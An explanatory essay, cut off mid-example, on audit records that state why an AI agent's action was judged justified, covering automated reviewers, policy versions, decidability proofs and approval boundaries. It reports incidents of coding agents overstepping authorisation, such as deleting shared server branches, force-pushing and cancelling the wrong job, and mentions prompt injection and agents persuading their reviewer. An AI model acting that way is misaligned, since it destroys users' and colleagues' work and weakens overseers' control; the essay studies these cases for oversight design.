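# Audit logs that record why an AI decision was judged justified or unjustified

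## What a justification record is, and how it differs from an activity log and an explanation

A justification record is a log entry that shows why a judge found a decision justified or unjustified. The judge may be a person, a court, a fixed rule or another AI system. The entry names the judge, the verdict, the standard the judge applied (a particular version of a rule, policy, instruction or law), the facts the judge relied on, and the steps from those facts to the verdict. Sometimes the verdict is that the evidence on file cannot settle the matter. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often keep the step in between: which rule someone applied, to what material and with what limits.

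AI agents now make many of these decisions. An agent is a language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop with software that lets it act. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests such as a command to run or a file to change. The software carries out each request and returns the result as text. Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

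Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents adapted from that log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. Developers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match against them and issued a delete command.

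### One event, three entries

Claude Code can export an event each time it accepts or rejects a tool call. If a standing permission had let the delete command through, the activity log, in the format that Anthropic documents, would contain roughly this, leaving out the time and the identifiers:

`tool_decision: tool_name=Bash, decision=accept, source=config`

Bash is the tool that runs typed commands. The command itself appears only if an administrator has turned on logging of tool details. The value "config" means that the software decided without asking anyone. The reason could have been project settings, company policy, the active permission mode or several other things, and according to the documentation, the event does not show which of them matched. The line records that a command was permitted and when, but it does not include the user's request or any judgment about whether the command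 fell within it.

An explanation of the same event would run as follows:

> The agent misread "old branches" as including those on the server and, in trying to finish the task, went further than the user intended.

This is close to Anthropic's own diagnosis. It tells a developer what to fix, and it hints at disapproval, but it contains no standard against which anyone could check that disapproval. A justification record supplies one:

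> Standard: the agent may do what the user has authorised, and anything it chooses on its own needs the user's agreement. Grounds: the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Step: a general request to clean up does not authorise a batch deletion. Verdict: unjustified, block. Judge: automated reviewer.

The automated reviewer is a separate model call that approves or denies what the agent proposes. Anthropic gives these reasons why its reviewer would block the command. A full entry would need more, including the version of the standard and pointers to the evidence.

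A justification record doesn't include the cause of the action. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is over-eager, it makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, somebody has planted hostile instructions in a file or web page that it reads, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. The remedy in all four cases is to block the action, so the entry above would be the same whichever of them led to the delete command. An engineer who wanted to prevent another such command would have to look for the cause elsewhere.

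Adding detail to an activity log does not turn it into a justification record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers of agents to capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design for agents, likewise says an audit trail should cover why the agent decided to act, but the entries in its sample code only have fields for details such as the time, session, action and any error. All of this material would help someone judge the decision later, but that person would still have to make the judgment. TechTarget, a trade publication, makes the same point about dashboards, which can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

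### Explained but unjustified, justified but unexplained

Writers on AI often use "explanation" both for an account of how a system reached a decision and for an account of the reasons that justify it. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of the regulation of AI in the public sector, separates the two. Descriptive explainability concerns the technical workings of a system, while normative explainability, which the paper also calls "justifiability", concerns the norms and reasons governing its decisions. Below, "explanation" always has the descriptive sense of an account of what caused a system to decide as it did, whether or not the decision was right.

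Philosophers of action draw this distinction more sharply, between motivating and normative reasons, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) applies it to algorithms. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act by some standard. In the paper's example, John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His reason fully explains the donation but does not justify it, since he knew he could have gone to his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

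A transparent algorithm can still make unjustified decisions. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that orders the queue for donated organs. It weighs the legitimate factors properly, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can see exactly why such a patient ranks lower, and seeing this will make them trust the algorithm less. In another of their cases, loosely based on a real palliative-care model, a model predicts when a patient will die. Even a perfect explanation of how the model reached its estimate would not settle whether the hospital should share that estimate with the patient.

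Paracetamol is an example of the opposite case, a justified decision from an opaque source. Doctors and patients have relied on it for decades because of clinical testing and the institutions behind that testing, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. An automated kidney allocation can likewise be justified without examining how the model works internally. Suppose a patient, Tom, complains that the system has placed him low in the queue. On this view, an adequate answer would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of life with those of other patients, and would test the result against society's other moral commitments.

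They also don't think the usual tools can show how it works. LIME, a widely used method, builds a simple linear model around a single decision after it has been made, so that a bank can tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have got them the loan. But this linear model closely matches the bank's model only near that one case. The next applicant gets a different linear model, and neither is the one the bank used to refuse them.

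In the paracetamol example, trials justify using the drug in general, but they don't establish whether this doctor should have given this dose to this patient. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes a similar gap in machine learning, saying that the information that justifies deploying a model for a whole population could differ greatly from what one person needs to understand and use a decision about themselves. A justification record concerns a single decision. The system's good track record may be one of the grounds it lists, but cannot replace a verdict on that decision.

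The causes of a decision become relevant again when the standard forbids a particular reason. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse loans to anyone below a certain income, and an applicant falls below it. The bank has a good normative reason to refuse. But if the model refused because of the applicant's race, and would have lent to a white applicant with the same income, most people would call the refusal unjustified. Babic and colleagues themselves provide much of the support for this objection. They allow that we may want race, ethnicity and religion never to enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. They also concede in a footnote that a bribe would be relevant to an appeals judge who otherwise ignores the trial judge's motives. In their flu example, a policy of treating the sickest patients first refuses Black patients at four times the rate of White patients. The policy may be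 justified if the White patients really are sicker, but may not be if illness is simply harder to detect in the Black patients, so somebody has to find out which is true before giving a verdict.

Despite the objection, the distinction between justification and explanation holds, but only in a qualified form. A judge can ignore what caused an action when the standard concerns only the action itself, as with a rule against deleting anything the user has not named. But if the standard forbids acting on a particular consideration, the explanation becomes one of the grounds for the verdict, which is then only as good as the evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

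### What comes up for judgment, before whom and when

An agent's action and a decision about a person call for different records. The standard for the branch deletion is what the user authorised, and most of the evidence lies in one working session. The standard for a credit refusal is a lending policy and the relevant law, the evidence comes from outside the system (income, debts, payment history), and the applicant has an interest in challenging the result. AI can also shape a decision without making it. TechTarget gives the example of hiring, where software may conduct the interview, summarise the transcript and score the answers before a recruiter chooses. A record naming the recruiter as judge and "the interview" as the ground would be misleading if the recruiter had read only the summary.

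An action may face several judges in turn. In Claude Code, fixed permission rules apply first. Some allow a command outright. Others tell the software to ask, and Anthropic explains that these take effect before any model reviews the action and always produce a prompt for the user. When the rules don't settle the matter, the judge depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user approves most consequential actions in manual mode, while a second model reviews them in auto mode. Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, it had become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

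An activity log can misidentify who made a decision. Its "source" field distinguishes a user who approved a request once from a user who told the software to stop asking. But Anthropic discloses that before version 2.1.216, the software also logged "user_reject" when the permission prompt had failed, so the entry attributed a refusal to a user who hadn't made one.

An action can also be judged after it happens. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Claude Opus 4.6, the company used an older model to check roughly a tenth of the new model's actions and flag worrying ones. Later verdicts like these can contradict earlier ones. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a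 seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Presumably a person had approved many of the harmful actions in the manual sessions. The later grades were also produced by a model, and Anthropic was grading its own product, but the approval and the later grade belong in separate entries, each naming its own judge.

An appeal also concerns a past decision, usually because the person affected disputes it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that the error may lie outside the model's internal logic, for example if a clerk typed in the wrong income. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four levels of challenge by how strongly each supports overturning a decision, and concludes that explanations, even combined with human intuition, reach only the lower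 two. The higher of those two shows only that some similar case is open to challenge. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) leaves open whether the explanation that helps someone decide to appeal is sufficient for the appeal itself.

Courts have long judged decisions by their stated reasons, and a trial judge's written opinion serves as a justification record. In many American federal appeals, as Babic and colleagues describe them, the appeals judge accepts the trial court's findings of fact and assesses whether the reasons in the opinion are sound, without trying to discover what actually motivated the trial judge.

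### Reasons from before the act and reasons from after it

That kind of review depends on reasons given at the time of the decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to government agencies, whose actions a court reviews on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. The department had ended a programme that shielded some immigrants from deportation. Nine months later, a new secretary defended the decision with reasoning that had little to do with her predecessor's, and the Court dismissed most of it as "post hoc rationalization". The department could have explained its original reasons more fully or taken a new decision with its own reasons.

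A judge who writes down reasons before a delete command runs does not know the outcome and has no damage to excuse, and the verdict can still stop the command. Someone who writes a rationale the next day knows whether the deleted branches mattered, can choose among the available grounds and may have a reputation to protect. The later rationale may be accurate, but Brandes argues that a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. The record format in *Record Sufficiency* therefore stores both the time of the decision and the time of writing, and one of its automatic checks tests the gap between them.

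Babic and colleagues see no necessary problem in a justification that comes after the fact, but they are answering a different question. An auditor can decide months later whether the deletion was right by the standard in force when it happened, perhaps with better evidence than anyone had at the time. Even if every deleted branch turned out to be abandoned, the auditor could note that no harm was done and still find the deletion unjustified because the user had not authorised it. But the auditor's text is poor evidence of whether the original judge allowed the command for the same reasons. A later entry is harmless as long as it gives its own date and names its own judge.

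An early date alone guarantees little. The acting agent can write a persuasive rationale before it acts, and Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from what the automated reviewer reads because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A judgment made before the act can also lack recorded reasons. The reviewer's first pass produces only a yes or no, and only the actions it flags receive written reasoning. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls. The other harmless calls went through without recorded reasons, so anyone who wants reasons for them will have to write them after the fact.

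## What the record must contain

The record below is a constructed example based on the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log, which is small enough to write out in full. The user's request and the agent's attempt follow Anthropic's account, but the policy, branch names, times and version numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry 0412 |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete from the shared server every branch matching `feature/*`. At 14:31 the pattern matched `feature/login`, `feature/search` and `feature/cache`. |
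| Information available | The user's messages in this session. The server's branch list at 14:31, with each branch's author and creation date. Nothing on whether colleagues still needed the branches. |
| Authorisation relied on | The user's message at 14:30: "clean up old branches". |
| Standard | Agent policy, version 3.2, rule 4: the agent may delete something from a shared server only if the user's request names the server or the item. Exception: items that the agent created in the same session. |
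| Grounds | (a) The command deletes branches from the shared server. (b) The request names neither the server nor any branch. |
| Exceptions considered | Did the agent create the branches in this session? No. The newest dates from March. |
| Alternatives | Asking the user which branches to delete, or deleting local branches only. The agent tried neither. |
| Verdict | Unjustified. Rule 4 applies, the request does not satisfy it, and the exception does not apply. Block. |
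| Judge | Automated reviewer, model version 5, instructions version 12. Decision and entry both at 14:32. |
| Outcome and later decisions | The command did not run. Added at 14:41: the user has asked the agent to delete `feature/login` from the server (see entry 0415). |

### What each field is for

The action field has to include every argument that changes the action's effect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper scores a log separately for the share of relevant actions it records and the share of necessary details it keeps for each one, because a log can list every action and still score close to zero for detail. The sample audit code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* has this weakness, because an entry for a typed command would read `execute_shell` whatever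 the command was. Even the full command may not be enough, since a pattern such as `feature/*` may match different branches a week later. Without the list of matches, nobody could later work out which branches the agent had tried to delete.

The record must also contain the information available at the time, so that a reader can judge the decision without hindsight. If someone discovers in October that a colleague needed `feature/search`, this field shows that the reviewer had no evidence of it. The field should also include earlier events in the session. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after reading customer records. If the log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that a person approved the reworded one, an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the policy.

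The record must contain the standard the judge applied, including its version. Without the standard, nobody can tell whether the judge applied the wrong rule or applied the right rule badly. Policies also change, so a reader who checks an August decision against September's text may find mistakes that nobody made. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a trace can capture tool calls and still omit the policy version that allowed them.

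The grounds are the available information that the verdict depends on. They let a reader work out whether the verdict still holds if a fact turns out to be wrong. If the branch list gave the wrong author for `feature/cache`, the verdict would still hold, because neither ground involves authors. If the user had really written "clean up old branches on the server", ground (b) would be false and the verdict would no longer hold. In a credit refusal, the same field would show whether a clerk's typing error in the applicant's income made any difference.

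An empty exceptions field could mean that the judge checked and found none, or that the judge never checked. Nian and colleagues have a similar problem with their measure of how much of an agent's run a log covers, which can't by itself distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each stage may be necessary. The equivalent for exceptions is to record each one with the result of the check and the evidence for it.

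Rejected alternatives matter only under some standards. Rule 4 doesn't compare options, so the verdict above would be the same if that row were blank. But if the policy required the agent to use the least destructive method available, nobody could apply it without knowing what else the agent could have done.

The authorisation is the particular permission the agent was acting on, here the user's message, as distinct from a general standard such as Rule 4. Without it, a reader can't tell who allowed the action or whether that person had the power to allow it. Tracing the authorisation is harder when agents delegate. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to a second, which uses a third-party tool to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can see what executed the request but not where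 it came from.

The record needs separate fields for the verdict and the outcome, because a reader can't infer the verdict from what happened next. A command may run because the reviewer found it justified, because the reviewer failed to respond, or because the user overruled the reviewer. The verdict field shows whether anyone judged the action, and the outcome field shows whether the verdict took effect and whether there is damage to repair. Later decisions go at the end of the record with their own times. The user's permission at 14:41 covers one branch from then on, so it doesn't make the reviewer's verdict at 14:32 a mistake, and nobody should edit that verdict to match it.

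Finally, the record must contain the judge's identity and version. If the company discovers an error in version 12 of the reviewer's instructions, it could not find the other verdicts it needs to reopen without this field. The field also shows when an agent has approved its own work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also generate the explanation and the validation that justify it.

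### How one missing field makes a verdict undecidable

Nian and colleagues give a formal account of what an audit has to deliver. They write a defensible verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from tampering. These five slots hold less than a justification record does. They take the policy as given, and they have no place for the grounds. An auditor fills them by reading the underlying record, and a gap in that record can leave ν empty.

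For this reason, checking a policy against a record has three possible results: comply, violate, and ⊥, which means that the record does not settle the matter. The paper's Proposition 1 describes one way of arriving at ⊥. In words, if a policy depends on a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could bear on the policy, then nobody can decide from the record whether the action complied. In slightly simplified notation, let L be the record and π the policy. F(π) is the set of fields that π requires, S(π) is the set of steps in the agent's run that could help to decide π, and R(s) is the set of fields about a step s that a reader can recover from L. Then:

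> If S(π) is not empty, and some field f in F(π) is missing from R(s) for every s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

To apply Rule 4 to the branch deletion, an auditor needs to know where the deletion takes effect, what the user's request said, and where the branches came from. The user's message (s₁) and the delete command (s₂) provide this information. The entry for s₂ includes the branch list.

| | Full record | Request deleted |
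|---|---|---|
| R(s₁) | time, user, text of request | time, user |
| R(s₂) | time, command, place, branch list | time, command, place, branch list |
| Rule 4 | violate | ⊥ |

According to the full record, the command deletes branches on the shared server. The request mentions neither the server nor any branch, and the branches existed before the session began, so the command violates the rule.

Without the text of the request, and the ground and verdict that rest on it, the record would be the same for at least two histories. The user may have written "clean up old branches", in which case the command violates rule 4, or "delete all the feature branches on the server", in which case it complies. Anyone working only from the record must give the same answer for both histories. "Comply" would be wrong for the first and "violate" would be wrong for the second, so the only correct answer for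 both is ⊥.

If the log kept the verdict but not the request, the reader would know that the reviewer had found the deletion unjustified but could not check that judgment.

Nian and colleagues' own proof is shorter because they define a policy as decidable only when the record contains every field it requires. A missing field therefore makes the policy undecidable by definition, and they acknowledge that this is "not a deep result". Taken literally, the definition is too strict. Suppose rule 4 also required a backup before any deletion, and the record omitted whether the agent had made one. The command would still violate the rule, with or without a backup, because the request did not name the server. The proposition holds if a field counts as "required" only when its value could change the verdict, given everything else in the record.

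A log's format can make whole classes of questions unanswerable before any events are recorded. If a log never stores users' messages, it can't show whether a deletion, payment or email followed any rule about what the user asked for, and recording more events in the same format won't help. Claude Code's exported events leave out the command by default, so they can't show whether a command followed any rule about what commands may do.

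Later investigation can't always fill the gap either. Nian and colleagues note that no analysis can recover a field that left no trace in any surviving material. An auditor could ask the user the next day what they had typed, but the answer would be new evidence, from someone who by then knows what the agent did.

The proposition covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check by comparing fields. Rule 4 is close to structural, since it depends on whether a request names something. Anthropic's reviewer applied a broader standard, that the agent may do what the user has authorised. Two careful people could read the same complete record and disagree about whether "clean up old branches" authorises deletions on the server. Nian and colleagues accept that their results don't cover such policies, and give the example of a rule against disclosing information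 that could identify a customer. For these policies, a complete set of fields lets people argue about the verdict on the evidence, but doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

### A proof that is neither an explanation nor a transcript

Proposition 1 is about what an auditor can decide afterwards. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, use a similar list of fields to decide whether an action may happen at all. They are concerned with agents that manage cloud computing systems, where an agent with broad permissions can issue a command that is perfectly valid and still take down a service. In their design the agent has no standing permission to make such changes. It proposes a change, and other software assembles a structured file called a Justification Proof, which has five parts:

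- the proposed change
- the state of the system and other relevant context at the time
- the policy basis, meaning the policies, versions and constraints that apply
- an assessment of the risk, which sets how much approval the change needs
- the boundary of execution, meaning the most that an approval could permit

In their example, an agent proposes to shut down a rented virtual machine because it appears unused. The proof identifies the machine and lists its current traffic, its owner, the services that depend on it, any protective labels and any incident in progress. It also cites the policy on destructive actions. If other services depend on the machine, the assessment may rate the change as critical. The boundary allows only this action on this machine, within five minutes, and only if a last check finds no active traffic. Several evaluators then examine the same proof and approve, reject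 or abstain. If enough approve, the software issues a temporary credential that works only inside the boundary.

He and Yu distinguish the proof from an explanation in ordinary language and from a transcript of the agent's reasoning. An explanation may persuade without being checkable, and they want evaluators to be able to revisit the decision without reconstructing the agent's internal process. The distinction is fairly convincing because the agent doesn't write the proof. They treat the agent as untrusted, and their software collects the context from inventories, incident systems and a map of dependencies. If the agent wrongly believed a machine was idle, that belief would be compared with the traffic data.

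However, the file establishes less than the name "proof" suggests. He and Yu write that a proof is only a claim until evaluators have examined it. Even an approved proof doesn't establish that the policy was sensible or that the context was complete. An outdated dependency map, for example, would mislead every evaluator in the same way, and a reader of the proof would see only that they had relied on the map.

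The five parts also leave out much of what a justification record needs. The approvals, the final decision and the outcome are in a longer record called the Evidence Chain, which links the original proposal to the proof, each evaluator's response, the credential and what the agent then did. Each response is kept separately, so a reader can tell a unanimous approval from a contested one. Refused proposals are recorded too. Neither the proof nor the chain has a separate place for exceptions or rejected alternatives, although the attached material could include them.

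The boundary, however, is a useful addition to the ten fields above. Entry 0415, which approves the deletion of `feature/login`, should include one that limits the approval to that branch, on that server, for a short time. Otherwise nobody could later tell whether the agent had stayed within what the user approved. The blocked command in entry 0412 doesn't need a boundary. He and Yu's test workload of 10,000 synthetic requests includes 300 in which the action drifts outside its boundary after approval.

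### Defending an action only with what the agent logged

Both of these designs date from 2026, but the idea of making an agent prove that its action was permitted is much older. In 2005, Cederquist, Corin and colleagues described a version in *An Audit Logic for Accountability* for people and programs that share data under agreed policies. Their system doesn't stop an agent from breaking a policy, but an authority may later audit the agent and demand a justification, which must be a formal proof that some policy permitted the action.

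When an agent logs an action, the entry has three parts:

⟨action, conditions, obligations⟩

Conditions are facts that the permission depends on. Obligations are things that the agent has done or promises to do in return. One of the paper's examples is a policy that lets people aged 21 or over drink alcohol if they pay ten dollars each time. The entry for Alice's beer would be:

⟨Alice drinks beer, {Alice is at least 21, beer is alcoholic}, {Alice pays $10}⟩

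At the audit, Alice's proof may use only the conditions and obligations in that entry. If she logged nothing, the authority treats the entry as ⟨Alice drinks beer, ∅, ∅⟩, with no conditions or obligations, and she can defend herself only if some policy allowed her to drink unconditionally. None does here, so she fails the audit even if she was 30 and had the money with her.

Agents need to log actions when they happen because the conditions that permit them can change. Cederquist and colleagues give the example of a permission that is valid only between 4 and 4.30 p.m. on a certain day. An agent that acted within that half hour but didn't log the action could not prove afterwards that it had acted in time. An honest agent will pass any audit if it checks before acting that it could prove its permission, logs the action with its conditions, and carries out its obligations.

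The rule discourages invented reasons because it fixes the list of usable facts when the agent acts, before the agent knows who will complain or about what. The agent also can't fill the list with convenient falsehoods, because the system assumes a trusted environment that certifies each condition, much as someone might check Alice's driving licence. Nor can the agent gain by leaving the entry empty and thinking of a reason later, since an empty entry makes most actions impossible to defend.

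The entry still contains only facts and promises, not the reasoning, and the agent doesn't have to produce its proof until the audit. Cederquist and colleagues acknowledge that the same action may have several valid justifications. An agent could therefore log every certified fact it can obtain, act for a bad reason, and pick the best argument once it knows what the auditor wants. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court applied a stricter standard, holding the government to the reasons it had given when it acted. An AI agent's record comes closer to that standard if it fixes the facts, the grounds and the verdict before the action.

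The logic is also useful for designing two of the fields, exceptions and authorisation. Its policy language has no word for "not", so a rule such as "you may delete a branch unless it is protected" has to become "you may delete a branch if it is unprotected". The agent must then obtain and log a certificate that the branch is unprotected. This makes the agent check the exception and removes the ambiguity of an empty field. For authorisation, the logic lets Alice rely on a permission from Bob, who has to justify having given it. An auditor can follow the permission from Alice to Bob if Alice's log shows where it came from.

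### What published guidance asks for

The guidance that companies are likely to follow covers these fields unevenly. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, rejected plans and the outcomes of its actions, as well as how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It separately calls for agents to carry verifiable proof of who authorised them and how far that authority extends. Together these requirements cover the action, the available information, the alternatives, the authorisation and the outcome, but the list of things to log does not include the standard used to judge a decision, the verdict or who reached it.

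FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, comes closer. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* sets out four tiers of record-keeping:

| Tier | What the organisation keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | No decision records, only basic security logs and a document explaining why |
| 1 | Data sources, times, tool calls and final decisions: enough to reconstruct what happened, but not why |
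| 2 | Reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call, with its confidence and alternatives where feasible |
| 3 | Full context, detailed reasoning and protection against tampering |

For the upper tiers, FINOS asks for a record of why the agent chose particular tools and argument values, which business rules and policies it considered, and when a person's input or approval affected the decision. It doesn't mention policy versions. The main content of the record is the agent's own reasoning. Even when written before the tool call, that reasoning is the agent's argument for its own action, and the tiers don't require a separate judge to accept or reject it.

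Some model providers hide part of a model's reasoning from their customers. FINOS concludes that organisations using such models cannot fully reach Tier 3 and should document the limitation. The missing reasoning matters for explaining what the agent did, but much less for a justification record. To judge the branch deletion, the reviewer needed the command, the request and the policy, all of which were available however much of the agent's reasoning was hidden.

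Public documentation has similar gaps. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Traces of what agents did were clearly visible in 37 of them, an independent check on the agent's work in four, a way to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one. These figures suggest that developers write far more about recording actions than about judging or correcting them. They don't show how common the controls are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

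### Cost, privacy and length

There are good reasons to record less. Full records take up storage and computing time and can expose private data, and nobody will read thousands of them.

Storage looks like the smallest of these problems. In He and Yu's prototype, the median Justification Proof was 6.4 kilobytes and the median complete record was 11.2 kilobytes, so ten thousand complete records of that size would need about 112 megabytes. This somewhat understates the storage needed, because each record holds only a short digest of the surrounding context, and someone still has to store the context itself.

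Generating the reasons may cost more. FINOS warns that detailed reasoning significantly increases the number of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Anthropic says its automated reviewer adds a small number of tokens per tool call, and it has stopped charging for them on several plans. But that reviewer generates reasons only for the actions it flags, so its token use is a poor guide to the cost of generating reasons for every action.

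Privacy is a more serious difficulty. A user's message may contain a customer's name or a password, and Shi and DiFranzo note that an agent's full history can expose sensitive data. FINOS recommends Tier 0 where the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of an audit. Nian and colleagues argue that the answer is to design the evidence better, by recording selectively, removing sensitive details, encrypting the record or storing hashes (short codes computed from a text that almost certainly change if anyone alters it). They concede that they haven't established which of these methods would keep enough detail for an audit.

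By their own proposition, some of the methods won't keep rule 4 decidable. A hash of the user's message lets an auditor confirm that a copy is genuine, but without a copy the auditor can't read the request, so rule 4 is as undecidable as if the field were missing. Encryption avoids this if the auditor can get the key. The log could also replace the message with the one fact that rule 4 needs, "request names the server or a branch: no". That protects the user and keeps the rule decidable, but the auditor has to trust whoever extracted the fact.

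Selective recording has a similar drawback. A company might keep only the fields its current policies require. If it adopts a new rule next year, or a court applies a standard the company hadn't considered, the information needed to reach a verdict may never have been recorded.

A record's length is easier to deal with, because nobody has to read all of it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different readers different views of the same source record, linked by a shared identifier. An auditor would see policy versions and permissions. A colleague whose branch disappeared might need only the action, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get the mistake corrected. Without the identifier, that colleague could not tell the company which decision to look at.

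How much detail to record should depend more on the action than on the kind of application. FINOS assigns its tiers by use case, and it lists software development with code reviews as suited to Tier 0 because human checks can replace detailed records. But code reviews examine changes to the code before they go into the main version, and deleting a branch from the server doesn't normally require one. Under Tier 0, the command in entry 0412 could therefore have run with neither a human check nor a record of why anyone thought it justified. A short log line is enough when an agent reads a file, but when it is about to delete something it can't restore, the log should include all ten fields, which take up only a few kilobytes.

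## Breaking a verdict into steps that can be checked

The ten fields preserve the material a judgment was based on, but entry 0412 fits all the reasoning into one row: the rule applies, the request doesn't satisfy it, and the exception doesn't apply. One row was enough because rule 4 is simple. Automated reviewers usually apply broader standards, and if they give reasons at all, they may do so in a paragraph of prose.

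Suppose a user tells a programming agent to "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a developer proposes to merge into a project. The agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the branch on the shared server, including its history, with the agent's own version. Anthropic uses this request and this action to illustrate what its automated reviewer has wrongly approved. A rationale for the approval might have read as follows (the wording is constructed):

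> The user wants the PR cleaned up. Rewriting its history is a normal part of that, so the push is fine.

An auditor who disagrees can't tell from this paragraph where the reviewer went wrong. The reviewer may have missed that a force-push can destroy a colleague's work, recognised the danger but assumed that the policy makes an exception for tidying up, or taken "clean up" as permission. The company would need a different fix for each mistake. Somebody would also have to interpret every one of a thousand such paragraphs before counting anything.

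The alternative is to split the judgment into typed steps. Each step has a fixed question and, where possible, a fixed list of answers.

| Step | Answer | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| What would the action really do? | Overwrite the branch's history on the shared server, which is hard to reverse | The command, run on a copy |
| Which rule does it meet? | The rule against force-pushes | The policy |
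| Does an exception apply? | No. The policy allows ordinary pushes to the branch in use, but not force-pushes | The policy's exceptions |
| Did the user authorise it? | No. "Clean up the PR" does not mention a force-push | The user's messages |
| Verdict | Block | The four answers above |

The last row requires no judgment, so a program can work it out from the other four and flag any record whose verdict doesn't follow from them. Each of the other rows can go to the person who knows most about it. A developer can check the effect of the command, the policy's owner can check the rule and its exceptions, and the user can say what they meant.

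People will still disagree about whether a vague request authorises something, but the disagreement is now confined to one row. Reviewers filling in a form have to pick an answer even when none fits, so each question needs a "cannot tell" option, and the record should keep a short free-text note beside the answers.

### Rules with exceptions

Most policies consist of rules with exceptions. A rule against force-pushes, for example, may not apply if the user asked for one. Logicians call such a rule defeasible, meaning that new facts can defeat its conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, if all whales are mammals and this animal is a whale, then it is a mammal, and nothing else you learn about the animal will undo that conclusion.

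The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode applies rules of this kind. Anthropic ranks them in four tiers:

- A hard block applies whatever the user wants.
- A soft block applies unless something overrides it.
- An exception overrides a soft block.
- Explicit user intent also overrides a soft block, but only if the user's message describes the exact action.

Write H for "a hard block matches", S for "a soft block matches", A for "an exception matches" and U for "the user explicitly asked for this". Then:

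> Block if H, or if S and not A and not U.

Imagine that a company has added a hard block on force-pushes to its release branch. The verdict on one push can then change twice as facts come in:

| What the reviewer learns | H | S | A | U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to force-push. The user said "clean up the repo" | no | yes | no | no | Block |
| The user now says "force-push this branch" | no | yes | no | yes | Allow |
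| The branch is the release branch | yes | yes | no | yes | Block |

Each verdict was right on the facts available at the time. If the record keeps all four values, a later reader can correct one of them and work out the new verdict. If it had only "force-push rule, block", the reader would have to judge the whole case again.

Like an empty exceptions field, a "no" in this table is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the condition is false or that the reviewer doesn't know. The effect of not knowing depends on the column. Without evidence of the user's intent, the push stays blocked, which is cautious. But if the reviewer doesn't know that this is the release branch, H is "no" and the push goes ahead. Anthropic says that under its default rules, the reviewer doesn't block a push merely because it can't tell whether the repository is public, but does block a forced deletion of a whole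 folder if it can't tell which folder the command would delete. Recording "unknown" as a separate answer would let an auditor find the approvals that depended on missing information.

The record should also identify who wrote the exception. Auto mode combines a company's rules with each developer's own, and Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override the company's soft block. An auditor who saw only "exception applies" might think the company had approved the exception.

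### Claims, grounds, warrants and rebuttals

The formula combines the answers but doesn't show why a given request counts as authorisation. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin offered a way to set out that kind of reasoning. He argued that everyday arguments have more parts than the premises and conclusion of textbook logic. The claim is what someone wants accepted, and the grounds are the facts they offer for it. The warrant is the general statement that justifies moving from those facts to the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant would fail.

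Another incident from Anthropic's log makes a good test. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent looked through the jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Set out in Toulmin's way, the agent's case is:

- Claim: the agent may delete this job.
- Grounds: the user asked to cancel "my job", and this job's name is the closest match.
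- Warrant: the job with the closest name is the one that the user means.
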